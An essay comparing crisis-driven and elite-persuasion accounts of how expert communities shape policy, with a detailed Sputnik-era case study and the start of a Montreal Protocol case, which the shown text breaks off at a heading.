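# How early expert communities gained influence: prepared proposals, crises and the slow persuasion of elites

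## Two explanations of expert influence and what each predicts

Small groups of experts have several times shaped public policy on a new technology or hazard before most politicians or voters understood it. Scientists advising the American government did this in the 1950s with space and defence research. Strategists and physicists later did it with nuclear arms control, as did atmospheric scientists with the industrial chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, have been trying to do the same. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, which is a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim, and whose knowledge officials rely on.

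There are two main explanations of how expert communities gain influence. On the crisis-and-proposal account, a community matters mainly because it has a usable proposal ready when a shock, such as a satellite launch or a reactor accident, sends officials looking for answers. On the elite-persuasion account, it matters mainly because it changes what officials, advisers and industry leaders believe over many years, and a shock, if one comes, does little more than determine when they act.

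The best-known successes tend to combine a crisis, a ready proposal and years of persuasion, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Suppose a government adopts an expert group's draft law six months after a disaster. The group had circulated the draft for a decade, and half the officials who handled it had attended the group's seminars. It would be hard to know which factor made the difference. This matters to a group planning its next five years, because it should be drafting bills if success depends on having a proposal ready when a crisis comes, but placing people in ministries if success depends on persuasion.

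### Proposals that wait for a problem

The crisis-and-proposal account draws mainly on the work of John Kingdon, an American political scientist who asked in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why governments attend to some subjects and ignore others. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, again raises the question of why governments also take up some policies for discussion and then never adopt them.

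Kingdon started from an idea in organisation theory, the garbage can model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing move through an organisation largely independently of one another. Kingdon explained, in a passage available in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, that people work out and defend solutions because it suits them, for instance to keep a job or enlarge a unit. They can start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to.

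Kingdon applied this to the American federal government and reduced the drifting elements to three streams. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, describe them roughly as follows:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them through indicators (accident rates, say), through feedback on programmes already running, and through focusing events, which are sudden and alarming occurrences.
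- The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have put forward as solutions.
- The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood, meaning what elected officials take the public to want.

Ideas develop slowly in the policy stream. Kingdon described a community of researchers, congressional staff, planners, academics and interest-group analysts who try out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. He compared the ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", where they collide, recombine and often fade. Specialists float a proposal, revise it in response to the reaction and float it again, often for years. Kingdon called this "softening up". By the end, the people who would have to act have heard the proposal so many times that it no longer sounds odd. He thought the proposals that survive are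 those that specialists consider workable, that fit the specialists' values, and that look likely to fit the budget and be accepted by politicians.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention shifts quickly while solutions take a long time to produce, which is why a proposal has to exist beforehand. In an invented example, an engineer spends eight years arguing for a national inspectorate of dams. She has published the design, testified to a committee twice, and cut the cost after a finance official objected. Few people outside her field have noticed. Then a dam bursts above a town, and for a few weeks ministers need something to announce. This opens a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. The engineer, or a legislator who has taken up her cause, now argues that an inspectorate is the answer to the dam failure.

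Kingdon calls the person who does this a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in promoting a proposal and joins it to a problem when a window opens. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes the line that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The entrepreneur also has to bring in the politics stream. If the government of the day campaigned against new agencies, the inspectorate probably fails however good the draft. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) lists, among the requirements for success, having the preferred solution available before drawing attention to the problem.

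A disaster, a new administration or a shift in the national mood can open a window, and some windows open on a known date. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a campaigners' guide that draws on Kingdon, also lists the reasons they close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people decide the effort is going nowhere, or no single alternative emerges. Because of the last reason, an expert community that brings five rival drafts may do little better than one that brings none. Cairney and Zahariadis judge that most windows close before anyone has had the chance to use them.

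Two years before Kingdon's book, the economist Milton Friedman made a similar point more bluntly in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. In the passage, available in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he argued that because of inertia, only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. When it comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw the job of people like himself as developing alternatives and keeping them available until politics caught up. Kingdon's theory does not support Friedman's "only", since elections and changes of mood also open windows. Friedman's stronger claim is easier to test, because one large policy change on an expert community's terms, with no crisis nearby, would count against it but not against Kingdon's theory.

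Kingdon's theory leaves out a good deal about the experts themselves. *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter on its parent theory, argues that such models explain when an agenda changes better than how or why. Kingdon's theory can explain why the dam inspectorate passed in a particular spring, but not why the specialists agreed on an inspectorate or why ministers believed them.

### What counts as a crisis

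To test whether crises matter, we need a definition of "crisis" narrow enough that an investigator could examine a case and find none. Kingdon used the word loosely. The push could come from a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, tightened the idea of a focusing event in 1997. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, give his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", so officials have no time to prepare a public position before the news gets out.

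The word "potential" matters because nobody can know in advance which event will seize the agenda, as Petridou and colleagues also stress. Birkland therefore defined the category by features of the event, without specifying its consequences. If he had reserved the label for events that changed policy, the claim that focusing events change policy would have been true by definition. His wording lets an investigator also count the events that didn't change policy. DeLeo and colleagues use American school shootings as one example. These capture attention but do not often lead to new policy, partly because the issue is bitterly contested and each side promotes its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's.

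Other theories of policy change define external shocks more broadly. Some count a recession or a swing in public opinion, and some count an important court ruling. A broad definition may suit other research, but here it would make the crisis-and-proposal account impossible to disprove, because almost any law will have had such a shock in the year or two before it.

The narrow definition excludes some very large crises. DeLeo and colleagues applied it to COVID-19 and decided that the pandemic did not qualify, although it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press, because it built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one region. They concede that the line is blurred, since the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic escalated fast enough to reach the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. Hazards that worsen gradually usually reach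 the agenda through indicators instead of focusing events, and someone, often an expert community, has to compile and explain those indicators.

### Experts who tell officials what the problem is

The leading statement of the elite-persuasion account is Peter Haas's 1992 *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas observed that most theories of international relations assume a state knows what it wants, and argued that this is often false on technical questions. A foreign minister who cannot tell whether a colourless gas is destroying the ozone layer cannot work out which treaty, if any, would serve the country's interests.

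Haas built his theory from three steps, which he called uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Uncertainty leads officials to seek advice on how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it. They lack this knowledge, though they already have rules of thumb for guessing at a rival's intentions. Few people can supply such advice, and those who can become what Haas calls "strong actors" as officials turn to them.

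Experts gain influence through interpretation, because those called in for facts also bring their view of the world. They can explain what caused a shock, what each response would probably do, and how a remedy in one field would disturb another. They can also tell a government what its interests are, and the answer sometimes surprises officials. Politicians still make the final choice, but experts who help design the policy narrow it by ruling out options that seem hopeless given their understanding of the problem.

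Institutionalisation makes the influence last. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their view comes to guide how those offices handle the subject. The number of such posts grew greatly in the decades before Haas wrote. According to figures he collected, about 70 independent countries had a total of 850 ministries around 1950, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975. The American federal government employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,000 in 1983.

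Members of an epistemic community, as Haas defined it, share four things: principled beliefs about what is worth protecting, causal beliefs about how the problem arises, criteria for judging whether a claim is valid, and a common policy aim. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but not goals. Keynesians might qualify. An interest group has shared goals but no agreed body of knowledge behind them. Haas proposed that if evidence undermined its causal beliefs, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, a contributor to his volume separated the scientists who studied whales from the managers of the whaling industry and from the environmentalists who lobbied against it. Haas did not show that real experts generally behave as his test requires.

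Researchers have since used the idea widely. In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, a look back after twenty years, Cross (2013) cites applications to Mediterranean pollution and to the committee that prepared Europe's monetary union.

Haas acknowledged the evidence against his theory. Earlier studies had found that science advice in Washington had only slight and short-lived effects on policy. Where experts split into factions, politics tended to decide the issue. Governments with the same findings have sometimes regulated differently, as the United States and Britain did with the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. The hardest test of the theory in his volume was the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, where John Ikenberry found that the economists' agreement mattered only in areas away from political conflict. A minister who has already decided may also call in experts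 to justify the decision and take the blame if it goes wrong. Haas replied that experts summoned for show sometimes end up shaping policy. That is plausible, but an investigator still cannot treat the presence of advisers as proof of influence.

### Learning that takes a decade or more

Two other writers considered longer periods. Paul Sabatier, a political scientist, developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s. An advocacy coalition is a set of groups and officials who share policy beliefs and act together over many years, usually against a rival coalition. As evidence accumulates, members give up details of their position but keep its core. Sabatier thought researchers should follow a policy field for a decade or more before judging whether anyone had learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues cite him as a reason for covering 25 years of American policy on infectious disease,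 although they were mainly interested in one pandemic.

He took the long period partly from Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how officials used social research. Weiss argued in the 1970s that officials rarely apply a particular study to a decision. Instead, research reaches them as general ideas, through colleagues, conferences and newspapers, and slowly changes which questions they ask and which answers seem sensible to them. She called this enlightenment, but recognised that bad research can spread the same way.

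If Weiss was right, the elite-persuasion account is hard to test through interviews. An official who absorbed an idea over ten years may sincerely deny that any expert influenced him, so interviews with officials will understate persuasion. Interviews with experts will overstate it, because they remember their meetings with officials.

### Where the two accounts overlap

Kingdon's softening up is persuasion. The lunches, hearings and redrafted bills that keep a proposal alive in the policy stream are also how, in Haas's theory, a community changes what officials believe. Somebody has to keep alive the ideas that Friedman describes as lying around, too, and he says a crisis may be "actual or perceived" without saying who gets people to perceive it.

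Haas's explanation also borrows from Kingdon's. Haas accepted that it often takes a crisis or shock to break institutional habit and make officials seek expert help. He thought that after a shock, leaders no longer know who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, and standard procedures stop working. He added that an expert finding that makes the news can itself be the shock, reaching the public and officials at once and pressing officials to act. Kingdon's scheme has more trouble with this case, in which the expert community supplies both the crisis and the remedy.

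Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, combine the theories by assigning a different group to each stream of policymaking. Epistemic communities define what is wrong in the problem stream, and advocacy coalitions fight for adoption in the politics stream. In the policy stream, "instrument constituencies" promote a particular tool, such as emissions trading, as the solution to one problem after another. This may well describe how large policy fields work, but in the early days of a technology, the same few dozen people may do all three jobs.

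The two explanations still disagree about the main problem officials face. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's theory as one about ambiguity, where there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Haas wrote about uncertainty, where officials do not know how something works. Better information reduces uncertainty but does not remove ambiguity. A minister can know everything about a dam failure and still choose whether to treat it as a matter of engineering, public spending or corporate greed. If officials mainly face ambiguity, the advantage goes to whoever arrives at the right moment with a proposal and a story that fits it. If they mainly face uncertainty, it goes to whoever they trust to explain the facts, and that trust takes years to build.

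### Where the predictions differ

Process tracing is the practical way to test the two explanations on a single case. It means checking whether the order of events and the documents match what each explanation predicts. The explanations differ on several points that can be checked in written records.

The two explanations predict different timing. The crisis-and-proposal account predicts years of polite indifference, then an event, then adoption within months, before the opportunity passes. The elite-persuasion account predicts gradual change, with budgets, internal memoranda and official speeches shifting before any event and continuing to shift if none comes. The date of adoption alone cannot show which account is right, because officials who were already convinced will also use a crisis to push through what they wanted. Evidence of what the decision-makers thought shortly before the crisis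 is more useful. For example, a minister's note from the month before an accident is stronger evidence than a dozen written the month after.

The text of the adopted law or treaty is a second source of evidence. If a ready proposal explains the experts' influence, the text should match a draft that predates the event, down to particular clauses, thresholds or institutions. Persuasion is harder to detect, because officials who have absorbed a community's understanding of a problem may write the measure themselves, in their own language. The resemblance will then lie in how the text defines the problem and which remedies it omits. A measure that officials drafted after a disaster, along lines no expert had proposed and on assumptions the officials had not held before, would count against both explanations.

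The two explanations also differ on who carries a measure through. Kingdon's entrepreneur can be almost anyone with a proposal and good timing, including a legislator who understands little of the science. Haas insisted that members of an epistemic community are not merely entrepreneurs, because their beliefs restrict what they will recommend, even when a different recommendation would suit their patrons or their careers. He suggested looking for them on lists of delegates to international meetings, among the people who write background reports, and among those who brief diplomats. Persuasion from inside looks likely if the people identified this way belong to a community whose members had held such posts for years, and unlikely if the measure came from an outsider whom officials first met after the disaster.

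The two explanations also differ on what happens after attention fades. Haas expected that after the crisis that brought a community in, officials would continue to defer to it and it would keep its position until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice. Kingdon's theory does not predict this. An entrepreneur can win a statute during the window, and an indifferent agency can then neglect it.

The two explanations differ most in what they predict when a crisis hits a field with no organised expert community, and when an organised community never faces a crisis. Adding the cases where both are present or both are absent gives a four-cell comparison.

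| | A focusing event occurs | No focusing event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **An organised expert community exists** | Both accounts predict that officials adopt the community's measure. Only timing, text and carriers can separate them. | Crisis-and-proposal: the measure stays on paper unless an election or a change of mood opens a window. Elite persuasion: officials adopt it anyway, slowly and in parts. |
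| **No organised expert community exists** | Crisis-and-proposal: the window closes unused, or officials take whatever proposal is to hand, whoever wrote it. Elite persuasion: officials fall back on habit and on interests they already had. | Neither account predicts early action on the hazard. |

Most famous case histories belong in the top left, because people write books about communities that had a plan ready when disaster struck. The two explanations make the same prediction in these cases, so collecting more of them does not help much in choosing between the explanations.

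The most informative combination is an expert community without a crisis. If such communities regularly get their measures adopted, Friedman's "only" is wrong, and Kingdon's concept of windows would have to be broadened to include ordinary politics. Nuclear arms control is the obvious candidate. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives an American expert community a key role in creating the shared understanding behind it, though whether the Cold War ever had a period without crises is open to argument. Failures are hard to find, because an expert group that spends fifteen years convincing nobody, in a field without a crisis, leaves little behind except reports. Any count that relies on published histories will therefore overstate how effective quiet persuasion is.

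A crisis without an expert community shows how governments respond on their own. Haas thought that institutions reuse what they already have, and he cited the Norwegian ministry that in the 1970s gave offshore oil rigs the safety regulations it had earlier written for oil tankers. The two explanations make different predictions if no community exists but a retired official or a trade association has written a usable draft. The crisis-and-proposal account gives that draft a good chance, because a government in a hurry needs a plan, whoever wrote it. The elite-persuasion account gives it a poor chance, because nobody in government has reason to trust the author's view of the facts.

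Cases with neither an expert community nor a crisis provide the baseline. If governments act on obscure hazards about as often in these cases as in the others, then expert communities and crises have both received too much credit.

Petridou and colleagues use a similar scheme for a different purpose. They sort six case studies by whether the crisis was fast-burning or creeping and whether the entrepreneur acted ahead of events or in response to them. All six involve a crisis and someone trying to exploit it, so the scheme can help compare strategies within a crisis but cannot show what would have happened without one.

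The cells take some care to fill in, because "organised community" covers both a prepared proposal and a history of persuasion, which the rival accounts need to keep separate. Some communities have only one. A group may have taught a generation of officials to worry about a hazard without drafting a proposal, so it has nothing to offer when the opportunity comes. Another may have an excellent draft that no official has read. Even a few such cases are useful, because they help separate the effect of the proposal from the effect of the persuasion. It is also unclear how organised a community must be. Adler's arms controllers were several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, and a strict reading of Haas's four criteria might exclude them.

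The rows and columns are not independent either. Haas expected communities to emerge and grow as officials demand more information, so they will be most common where a problem already worries people. Some of the policy that follows would have come without them. Communities also cause some of the shocks by publishing alarming findings. Simply counting adoptions in each cell would therefore attribute effects of the underlying hazard to the communities.

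Haas's own advice on method partly addresses this. He recommended comparing countries and organisations where a community had been active with others where it had not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. Shocks that cross borders suit these comparisons well. When a reactor fails in one country, governments elsewhere learn of the same event within days of each other, but only some of them have a well-placed expert community.

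## Sputnik and the American scientists who were already advising government

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A year later the United States had a presidential science adviser, a civilian space agency, a new military research agency and a large programme of federal aid to education. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had more than doubled. Scientists had been advising the government on most of these subjects for years, so this is one of the cases where both explanations predict success. It is a better test than most because nearly the same group of scientists met the president six months before the launch and again eleven days after it, and an aide took minutes both times.

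### A shock the president played down

Sputnik largely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The public learned of the launch almost as soon as officials did, and it was alarming because a rocket that could lift an 84-kilogram sphere into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. As Wagner explains in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the launch was not a complete surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that began in July 1957, but Americans had assumed theirs would go up first.

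President Dwight Eisenhower did not share the alarm, and told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". On 8 October, his deputy defence secretary had told him that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had also advised the White House that day that nothing in the Soviet achievement called for a change in American research. Eisenhower had secret intelligence as well. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, writes that Eisenhower knew the armed services and intelligence agencies were greatly exaggerating Soviet strength, but could not say how he knew.

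Historians disagree about how far the public panicked. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, argued that Eisenhower was right to refuse hasty measures but failed to persuade Americans that they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski later argued that most Americans never panicked. In his account, which Wagner sets against Divine's, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and the defence industry and scientists joined in because they saw a chance of government money. *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of those weeks, offers some support for this. It cites an aide to Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, who remembered Johnson planning a public inquiry on the night of the launch. If Mieczkowski is right, some of the people who gained from the crisis had also helped to create it.

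### The same advisers before and after

In 1950 William Golden, a banker advising the government's budget office, recommended that the president appoint a science adviser. In April 1951 President Harry Truman instead created a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which prepared the economy for war. Truman never asked the committee for advice, according to Rigden, and its members nearly resigned together.

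The scientists had more influence under Eisenhower. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a member of the committee from the start, led a secret study of surprise attack for him in 1954 and 1955. Another member, Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, used that study to press for the U-2 spy plane, whose photographs later helped Eisenhower discount claims of Soviet superiority. The committee's chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, had been friends with Eisenhower since the late 1940s, when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University and Rabi taught there.

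Friendship and access did not get the scientists what they wanted in 1957. Early that year the defence secretary cut support for basic research by 10%, and the air force and navy prepared to cancel 600 research projects. On 29 March the committee took its case to Eisenhower. According to the minutes, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi explained that a fixed budget and rising costs were squeezing research. Land said that only the president could make sure research got proper emphasis. Rabi then asked only for a statement from the National Security Council in support of basic research. Eisenhower accepted that such research was important but doubted how much of it the federal government should pay for. He asked for some "simple yard sticks" to decide, and made no commitment.

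The committee met Eisenhower again on 15 October, in a meeting that Wagner says the White House had planned before Sputnik. Eleven of the fourteen scientists and officials on the committee's side had also attended the March meeting. This time Eisenhower opened by asking what they would propose. Rabi said the Soviets could overtake the United States unless it took vigorous action, and he asked for a presidential science adviser. Killian added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower agreed to both. He remarked that people were alarmed and thinking about science, and that the alarm might be useful.

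Eisenhower announced Killian's appointment on 7 November, 23 days after the meeting. The Eisenhower Library records that two weeks later he enlarged the committee and moved it into the White House, and it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. According to *Turnabout*, a Time news report from that November, a reporter had asked Eisenhower a few weeks earlier whether he might name a science adviser, and he had replied, "I hadn't thought of that."

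Almost the same people attended both meetings, and they trusted each other about as much, but the president had become willing to act. The comparison is imperfect because the requests differed. An adviser costs almost nothing, while in March the scientists had wanted Eisenhower to back spending he doubted was the government's job. Still, he moved from polite interest to agreement in under seven months, and no new argument from the scientists explains the change.

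*Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (Wang, 2007) describes Eisenhower's choice between two camps of scientists. Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, publicly called for a massive acceleration of work on thermonuclear weapons. Rabi's group said that the country was still ahead overall and should spend its money on basic research and science teaching. Both camps had eminent members and a programme ready, so the crisis does not explain why Eisenhower listened to one and not the other. He chose the group he knew and trusted, although its advice also suited a president who was trying to hold down defence spending.

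A third group had a finished plan but achieved much less. A panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had chaired the Ford Foundation, had been studying American defences since the spring. It briefed Eisenhower on 4 November, a month after the first Sputnik launch and one day after the launch of a second, much heavier Sputnik. According to Rigden, its report warned that the Soviet Union could devastate the United States and urged fallout shelters on an enormous scale. Despite the favourable timing, Eisenhower thought the panel's picture of Soviet strength was wrong, and he never built the shelters. This is hard to explain if influence comes from having a proposal ready in a crisis, but it makes sense if influence depends on persuading elites, because Eisenhower had better information and other advisers.

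### A physics course that already had money

Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist, joined the Science Advisory Committee in 1952. Four years later he set out to replace the physics course in American high schools. He formed the Physical Science Study Committee, a team of university physicists, schoolteachers and education specialists modelled on the wartime radar project. Anthony French, an MIT physicist, dates its first National Science Foundation grant, of $300,000, to November 1956. Forty-eight members attended the first planning conference that December, according to Physics Today's *Physical Science Study Committee* (1957). The team already had its own offices opposite MIT when The Harvard Crimson's *Newton and the Doorbell* (1957) described the project two weeks after Sputnik.

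Zacharias and his colleagues had persuaded a federal agency to pay for a new curriculum before any satellite was in orbit, and nobody had blocked the project. Fear of the Soviet Union may not have been their main motive. According to *Full-Contact Physics* in MIT Technology Review, the historian John Rudolph thinks they worried more that the public was growing irrational and suspicious of science.

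Sputnik changed the amount of money available for such work. The National Science Foundation has published its annual budgets. Its fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1958 began three months before the launch, and fiscal 1959 was the first to begin after it.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Education ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 12.49 | 2.08 |
| 1956 | 15.99 | 3.52 |
| 1957 | 38.63 | 14.30 |
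| 1958 | 49.51 | 19.21 |
| 1959 | 132.88 | 61.29 |
| 1960 | 158.60 | 63.74 |

The National Science Foundation's education budget was growing rapidly before Sputnik. It quadrupled in 1957, a faster rise than in any year after the launch. In his short history *The National Science Foundation*, George Mazuzan, the agency's historian, explains that reports about Soviet schools had led Congress to press the Foundation to train high school teachers. The Foundation reluctantly ran one small summer institute for them in 1954, but by the summer of 1957 there were institutes in all but five states. Kingdon would call those reports indicators, and they increased funding without any focusing event.

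But that growth had slowed before the launch. The total rose by 28% in fiscal 1958. At that rate, it would have reached about $63 million in 1959, less than half the actual figure. This comparison probably understates Sputnik's effect. Mazuzan puts the 1958 appropriation at only $40 million, about level with the year before, and the higher figure in the table may include money that Congress added after the launch. The Foundation used the new money to expand the teacher institutes and to support new courses in biology, chemistry and mathematics alongside the physics course.

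Federal money for laboratory buildings came more slowly. In June 1957, before Sputnik, the Foundation recommended cautious federal help for university research facilities. In Mazuzan's view, Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along this course. Even so, the Foundation's grants for graduate laboratories did not start until 1960.

### An education bill made from old parts

Bills for federal aid to education had been failing for more than a decade. The Harvard Crimson's *Educators Ask Huge Federal Student Fund* (1948) reported that the National Education Association, the main teachers' organisation, had a plan for 20,000 federal scholarships. The Senate repeatedly passed aid bills, but none got through the House of Representatives. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, explained why in an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National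 Defense Education Act* (1983). The Chamber of Commerce fought any federal role in local schools, and opponents could always raise what he called "Reds, race, and religion". An amendment against racial discrimination, for example, made southern members withdraw their support, and the question of Catholic schools divided others.

Congressmen and the Eisenhower administration were working on education and the shortage of scientists before Sputnik. Carl Elliott, an Alabama congressman, had entered the House to create scholarships for students, and according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* he kept introducing education bills that stalled. The administration had been studying the shortage of scientists since 1953. In *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, Johanningmeier (2012) describes the committees it set up, one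 on scientists and engineers and another on education after high school, and complains that the familiar story of Sputnik and the education act leaves them out. A bill in Congress titled the *Defense Scholarships Act of 1955* had already presented education as defence.

McClure saw the opportunity shortly after Sputnik's launch. He wrote a memorandum to his chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, who was in Europe, and asked Hill's secretary to put it on top of the pile for his return. Hill called the staff over within ten minutes of reaching his office. They consulted the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the American Chemical Society and groups of engineers and language teachers, and by mid-December they had a list of what each wanted. They worked on a bill with Elliott, who had similar ideas, and had it ready by January.

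McClure is close to a textbook policy entrepreneur, and he described this as an opportunity "which would never come again". His account needs some caution, since he was recalling his own greatest success 25 years later. For instance, he said he invented the act's title, but Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas told another interviewer that he had suggested the words "National Defense" himself.

The staff put the bill together only after Sputnik, from what McClure called "a collection of proposals from all sorts of people". The education department produced its own bill at about the same time, and it came out much the same because, McClure said, its officials had talked to the same people. This fits the elite-persuasion account. Specialists had agreed for years on what was wrong and roughly what to do, so two groups working separately could draft similar bills within weeks.

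The crisis was not enough to pass the Murray-Metcalf bill, a rival measure before the same Congress. The National Education Association's leaders backed it because they wanted money for teachers' salaries and school buildings. It had a powerful lobby and a real need behind it, but it never reached the floor of either house. Davis (2011), who worked in the association's building that summer, thinks in *The NDEA and American Education* that the bill's weakness was that Congress had never passed general aid of this kind. The Hill-Elliott bill offered loans and grants for specific purposes, for which there were precedents. Delegates at the association's convention voted to support Hill-Elliott despite their leaders' pleas.

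The bill passed without its centrepiece, the National Defense Scholarships. They had a whole title in H.R. 13247, the version that a House committee sent to the floor, but members denounced them as waste and socialism, and the House left students with loans. McClure remembered this as a clever trick by Elliott, who drew all the opposition to the scholarships and then gave them up so that the rest could pass. The concession may have had that effect, but Elliott had come to Congress to create scholarships, so it seems unlikely that he planned from the start to lose them. A Republican staff member also added a loyalty oath for people who received money under the act. No education group had asked for it, and universities fought it for years.

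Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* on 2 September that year, though he was uneasy about a federal role in schools and saw the programme as temporary. The act paid for student loans, school counselling, and equipment and teaching in science, mathematics and languages. It also allowed 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. The Hechinger Report puts the act's total funding at $887 million.

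### Two new agencies and a rocket in storage

The army's satellite plan was the most literal example of a proposal prepared before a crisis. Its rocket team, under the German engineer Wernher von Braun, had wanted to launch a satellite for years, but in 1955 the administration gave the job to a navy project, Vanguard, to keep it separate from the secret missile programmes. In September 1956 one of von Braun's rockets climbed 682 miles, high enough to put up a satellite. Wagner writes that officials had warned von Braun not to put one in the nose. On the night of Sputnik, von Braun happened to be showing the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, around his base in Alabama, and told him he could launch a satellite in sixty days. Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on 6 December. The army launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958.

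McElroy responded by setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Pentagon in February 1958. Of the post-Sputnik measures, it owed the least to any long campaign by scientists. McElroy, who had run the soap company Procter & Gamble, wanted one office in charge of new space and missile research because the army, navy and air force were each building their own programs. ARPA controlled American space projects for a few months, until the government decided which agency would run the civilian ones permanently.

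That decision involved the advisers again. Nobody had a finished design for a civilian space agency when Sputnik was launched, and in the following months officials considered giving responsibility for space to the military, the Atomic Energy Commission, a private contractor or a new department of science. One of Killian's first jobs was to compare the options, and according to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), some of the ideas in one of his early memorandums shaped what followed. In March 1958 he and two other senior officials recommended building on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body that had done research for aircraft makers since 1915. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July. The agency opened on 1 October with nearly 8,000 staff, most of them from the committee.

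The Sputnik crisis created the demand, and advisers who had been in the White House for only a few months helped decide how to meet it. A ready proposal mattered less than having laboratories and people that NASA could take over. Killian's influence also depended on his recent appointment, which was prompted by Sputnik, so NASA was not simply a result of earlier persuasion.

### Speed, scale and content

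Historians who seem to disagree about Sputnik are partly explaining different things. Walter McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) treats it as a political shock that led the American state to organise technology on a large scale. Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981) follows the bargaining in Congress over the National Defense Education Act and has the Sputnik crisis in its subtitle. It was for years the main book on the act, according to a review of Urban's *More Than Science and Sputnik*. Urban starts from the long campaign for science teaching before 1957 and argues that the act owed much to politicians' existing agendas. He also finds that the act contained surprisingly little science. Davis accepts nearly all of this but still thinks the reaction to Sputnik made the act possible.

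Davis's position fits the evidence best. Much of what the government adopted came from people who had been arguing for it since the early 1950s or before, which is why Urban and Johanningmeier can trace it back to them. The sudden speed and the jump in money are much harder to explain without the satellite. Persuasion alone had raised the Foundation's education budget from $2 million to $14 million in two years, but it had not got a general education bill through the House or won the scientists a firm promise in March 1957. These measures might have come anyway, since school enrolments were rising quickly and the administration's own committees were already asking for more scientists. Without Sputnik, a delay of several years seems more likely than no action at all, though scholarship bills had been failing since the 1940s, so the delay could have been long.

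The Foundation wrote in *Reappraisal and Reorganization* (1959) that the urgency of late 1957 had already faded. But its funding continued, and by 1968 its budget was close to $500 million. NASA and ARPA also lasted. The scientists' influence on the president was less lasting, and Rigden dates its decline from the end of John Kennedy's presidency. Under Richard Nixon, the committee questioned a missile defence system and its chairman publicly attacked a supersonic airliner, both of which the White House supported. Nixon abolished the whole advisory system in early 1973.

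Haas's theory does not predict this loss of influence, because no later crisis had discredited the scientists' advice. They had depended on a president who liked them. Shortly before he died in 1969, Eisenhower told Killian that the scientists were one of the few groups he had met in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves.

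## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within three years they had turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Governments had agreed to negotiate two months before British scientists' 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica appeared in print, and the chief American negotiator later testified that most scientists at the time thought the hole was an anomaly. This evidence does not fully fit the usual explanation, a simple version of the crisis-and-proposal account in which the discovery alarmed governments into acting. Jehn (2026), for example, calls the hole a focusing event and writes that things only really got moving after its discovery.

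Part of the disagreement comes from treating the Montreal Protocol as a single result. Governments had to agree on a treaty, settle on a 50% cut when several wanted no more than 20%, and later give up CFCs altogether. The ozone hole may have influenced some of these decisions more than others.

### A ban without a crisis

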